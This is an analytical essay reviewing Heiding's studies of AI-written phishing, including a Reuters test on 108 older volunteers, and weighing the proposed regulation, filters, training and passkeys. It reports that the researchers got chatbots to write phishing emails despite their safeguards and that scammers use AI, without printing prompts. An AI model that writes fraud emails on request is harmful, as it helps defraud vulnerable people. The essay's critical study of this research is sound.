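Heiding's work gives good reason to think that AI makes tailored phishing much cheaper. It does not show that attackers gain more than defenders, because the group did not measure how many people use effective filters or how well those filters work when attackers adapt.

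## Heiding's policy arguments and the study of older people

Heiding does not expect safeguards to stop phishing on their own, because a phishing email and a legitimate one can be identical. The same invitation to apply for a research post could be ordinary recruitment or phishing, depending on whether the post exists. Heiding and colleagues note that the models that write phishing emails also write honest marketing and recruitment messages. A model that refused every request for a persuasive email with a link would be useless to many charities and shops.

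Heiding and his co-authors got the models they tested to write phishing emails despite the safeguards, though in 2025 Claude and GPT-5 refused more often than the other four. Competition may help explain why safeguards are weak. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users (*We set out to craft a phishing scam*, September 2025).

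The argument has limits, because refusing to help someone who openly says they want to commit fraud does not harm honest users. O'Neill and Heiding (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, also accept that even weak safeguards may deter less determined attackers.

### The study of older volunteers

Heiding worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on older people. The reporters used chatbots to write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Heiding then sent one to three of them to each of 108 unpaid volunteers from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers knew only that they were in a behavioural study on emails.

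Twelve of the 108 people (11%) clicked a link. With a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes those who clicked as "compromised", but the link only opened a page with an explanation of the study and some questions.

The difference between the 11% rate and the 54% rate from the 2024 experiment does not show that older people are harder to deceive. The 2024 emails drew on research into each recipient, while the older volunteers all received the same few messages. Many of the students also had reason to want the research work on offer. In addition, the 54% is a rate for one email per person, while the 11% counts anyone who clicked at least one of several.

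The 268 emails sent to the older volunteers drew 12 clicks, a rate of 4.5% per email. Reuters offers a benchmark from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their own employees with 5.8% of test emails. Because Proofpoint's figure is also per email, it should be compared with the 4.5% rather than with the share of volunteers who clicked, which was about twice Proofpoint's figure. The volunteers therefore did slightly better than the employees.

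The study had no comparison group of younger people or of older people who received human-written emails, so it cannot show that age makes people more vulnerable or that AI makes the emails more effective. Using the nine most persuasive emails probably raised the click-through rate. Heiding and Lermen suggest that receiving several messages within a few days may have made the volunteers more cautious and lowered the rate.

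The study is also too small to rank the chatbots. Emails from Meta's models drew eight of the 12 clicks, Grok's drew three and Claude's one, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. But there were only nine emails, so the subject of a message may have mattered more than which model wrote it. An 85-year-old retired physician clicked on one of Meta's emails, which offered older people a discount on groceries and household services, but told Reuters, "I don't really need a discount."

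Google responded to Reuters by retraining its Gemini chatbot, which had written phishing emails for the reporters but was not part of the test on volunteers. Anthropic said that using its AI to write phishing emails breaks its rules and can lead to a ban, and Meta said it invests in safeguards and keeps testing its models. OpenAI declined to comment on the results but said it works to disrupt scams. DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

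Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. Heiding's group assumes $136 per successful attack in its profit model. The FBI figures cover all online fraud, not just phishing, and people may be more likely to report large losses, but the figures suggest that attackers can make far more than $136 from an older victim.

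Heiding also had a political reason to study this group. In a 2025 funding request on Manifund, he wrote that scams against older people "resonate strongly with policymakers" and show who is losing from the AI race.

### Rules for AI companies

Heiding wants governments to require regular testing of AI models. O'Neill and Heiding propose independent, standardised security audits with published results. In the 2026 journal article, Heiding and colleagues go further and call for tests before release that use methods like their own, which would mean sending emails to people.

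Experiments on people are the best way to find out whether an email works, but they would have to be much larger than Heiding's to compare models reliably. Distinguishing a model whose emails have a click-through rate of 10% from one whose emails have a rate of 15% would take nearly 700 people for each model. Developers release new models every few months, so testing each one this way would be slow and expensive. Heiding's group hopes to enlarge its studies "by multiple orders of magnitude" and is collecting results from its tests on older adults in a benchmark called ScamBench.

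He also wants AI companies to be liable when criminals misuse their models. Heiding and Lermen would legally require the companies to monitor for such misuse and would let victims sue over losses caused by inadequate safety measures. This would be a significant change in the United States. Reuters cites a recent Texas law that makes AI-assisted financial scams a crime but does not hold the AI provider responsible.

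Liability is hard to reconcile with Heiding's argument about safeguards. If nobody can tell a phishing email from an honest one by reading it, a company that is liable for the text has a reason to refuse honest customers too. It would make more sense to hold companies responsible for how they respond to suspicious behaviour, such as one account writing to thousands of strangers under different names. Heiding and colleagues propose identity checks and monitoring of this kind, but these would not affect criminals who run a model on their own computers, as the researchers in Braunschweig did.

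### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits eight kinds of AI practice. Heiding and colleagues argue that AI phishing breaches three of these prohibitions, but only one is a good fit.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Phishing that leads to serious financial loss fits this description. Heiding and colleagues also argue that their emails worked subliminally, citing the many participants who said an email felt legitimate without explaining why. This evidence is weak, and they don't need it because the article also covers deceptive techniques.

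Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The researchers apply it to the career ambitions of students and academics, which stretches the wording. Fraud aimed at older people would be a much better example.

The weakest argument rests on Article 5(1)(f), which restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and education. Heiding and colleagues concede that their study does not explicitly use emotion recognition, but argue that their tool's reconnaissance infers people's psychological states from their public posts. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as ones that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, so reading posts would not count.

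Even where the prohibition applies, it may achieve little. It covers practices, so a model's ability to write a phishing email is not itself a breach, and people who commit fraud are already breaking the law. Heiding and colleagues also point out that the Act applies only in Europe, while phishing crosses borders, so they call for international cooperation on enforcement.

### Filters, training and public information

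Heiding's main technical recommendation is to use AI to filter email. In the 2026 article, he and his colleagues tell organisations not to wait for attacks to intensify, because the technology is "ready and effective". They write that AI's effect on cybersecurity depends on whether defenders deploy it before attackers fully exploit their advantages.

Heiding and Lermen are much less confident. In November 2025, while the journal was still considering the other article, they wrote that AI detectors face "fundamental limitations" because the text of a message does not reveal its purpose and attackers have access to the same models. The two positions are partly compatible, since a filter can also check the sender's address and whether the sender and recipient have corresponded before. But Heiding's group tested the method on only 18 legitimate emails, which is too few to call it "ready".

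Heiding would also tailor protection to each user. An attacker's tool builds a profile of a target's interests and weaknesses, and a defender could use the same profile to teach that person which attacks are most likely to fool them. A spam filter could also use it to advise the user when a suspicious email arrives. However, an employer that kept these profiles would hold a record of how best to deceive each member of staff, which would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

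The evidence on workplace training is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-month experiment that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who clicked saw either a training page or, in the control group, an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more, as some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others around 30%.

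Some of the training pages explained the warning signs in the email the person had just clicked. But employees closed the page within ten seconds in over half of sessions, and fewer than 24% formally completed the training. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish a course may differ from those who do not.

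Heiding proposes tailoring the lesson to the person, which this experiment did not test. Tailored lessons might hold people's attention better, but they would face the same lack of interest. His idea of giving advice alongside a suspicious email is more promising, because the advice reaches people before they click and does not rely on them remembering a lesson.

Heiding and colleagues also propose removing some of the information that attackers use. They sort a person's public information by whether it is useful to that person, to attackers, to both or to neither. They suggest starting with whatever helps only attackers, and expect that most people could delete some of it without losing much.

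The Braunschweig study suggests that Heiding's scheme would not help much. Employees with short profiles clicked on personalized emails about twice as often as those with the longest profiles, so an attacker seems to need only a few facts. The most useful are likely to be a person's employer and field of work, which professionals usually want others to find and which would stay online under the scheme.

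### Verifying senders and protecting logins

Some defences work even if nobody recognises the phishing email. Heiding and Lermen propose digital identity systems that let recipients verify who sent a message, and identity checks for anyone who buys an internet domain. Domain checks would have affected Heiding's 2024 experiment, in which the emails came from domains the researchers had bought for it. Such checks would be less effective against attackers who use other people's services. Alan LeFort, the head of a security company, writes in *The fake Rolex problem* that current phishing emails often go through genuine accounts and genuine Google and Microsoft addresses.

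There is also a strong case for changing how people log in. Many phishing emails lead to a fake login page, where the victim types a password and perhaps a one-time code that the attacker immediately uses on the real site. A passkey prevents this because it is a secret stored on the user's phone or computer, which the device will use only with the website it was created for. Even a user who is fooled by a fake page has nothing to type into it. This protection does not depend on how well the email was written, so a better language model gives the attacker no advantage.

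Passkeys do not stop every kind of phishing. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* warns of device code phishing, in which the attacker gets in through the genuine login process. A passkey also would not have helped the retired physician in the Reuters study, who had once given his card details to a real scammer claiming he owed delivery fees. His bank blocked the $200 charge. For payment fraud, the bank's checks can matter more than the email filter or the login.

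### Incentives and national strategies

Companies also need a reason to pay for these defences. Heiding (2025), in *72% of cyber leaders say risks are rising*, argues that governments should create "clear, quantified incentives" that show business leaders how spending on security saves money, rather than rely on subsidies alone. For phishing, this requires knowing how often a click leads to a loss, which Heiding's group had to estimate from marketing data.

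The article draws on the Belfer Center's *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (2025), which Heiding co-wrote. The scorecard compares the national strategies of Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States on 70 criteria. Most of the strategies neglect small businesses and vulnerable groups. The American strategy scored highest overall but poorly on protecting individuals and their data, while Japan's weaker strategy gave more attention to vulnerable people.

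Heiding and his co-authors acknowledge that the scorecard grades what governments wrote in their strategies and does not measure results, which can be very different. Heiding notes that most of these strategies emphasise training more security staff, yet a World Economic Forum survey found that the skills gap had grown by 8% since 2024.

### How the figures spread

Heiding's results have reached a much wider audience than his papers, often without the details needed to interpret them. Microsoft's summary of its 2025 report gives click-through rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". These rates come from Heiding's 2024 experiment, but the summary does not name the study or mention its 101 volunteers. Microsoft says in an endnote that all data come from its own incident response team unless otherwise stated. It also says on the page that it screens five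 billion emails a day, so a reader could easily assume the 54% comes from those emails.

PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* presents the 54% and 12% rates as Microsoft's findings. It also repeats the full report's claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding's preprint makes the same claim, but the estimate depends heavily on the preprint's assumptions. Microsoft's web page for the report describes AI phishing as three times more effective than traditional campaigns, although rates of 54% and 12% imply 4.5 times.

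Others credit the wrong source or overstate the result. The security company Adaptive Security attributes the 54% to research in Harvard Business Review, but Heiding's article there appeared six months before the 2024 experiment and reported the earlier one. Think Global Health writes that the Reuters test "demonstrated how scammers are using AI chatbots", but the test showed only what reporters and a researcher could do with them.

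### Evidence of criminal use

There is separate evidence that criminals use AI. Reuters interviewed three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups run large-scale online fraud. They said they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions convincingly. Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught and banned scammers trying to use Claude for phishing, and its head of threat intelligence said that people were using Claude to make their messages more believable.

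Reports from 2026 describe the same trend. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says that scam compounds are rapidly adopting AI tools. AARP, which represents older Americans, reports that the FBI has warned of a steep rise in AI-enabled scams, including phishing emails, cloned voices and deepfake videos.

It is much harder to tell how much difference AI makes. C4ADS notes that reported fraud losses in the United States more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $12.5 billion, but that period began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The former scam workers' accounts suggest that AI is useful to criminals partly because it helps them continue a conversation after the first message, in a language they may not speak. Heiding's experiments end when someone clicks a link, so they do not measure that advantage.
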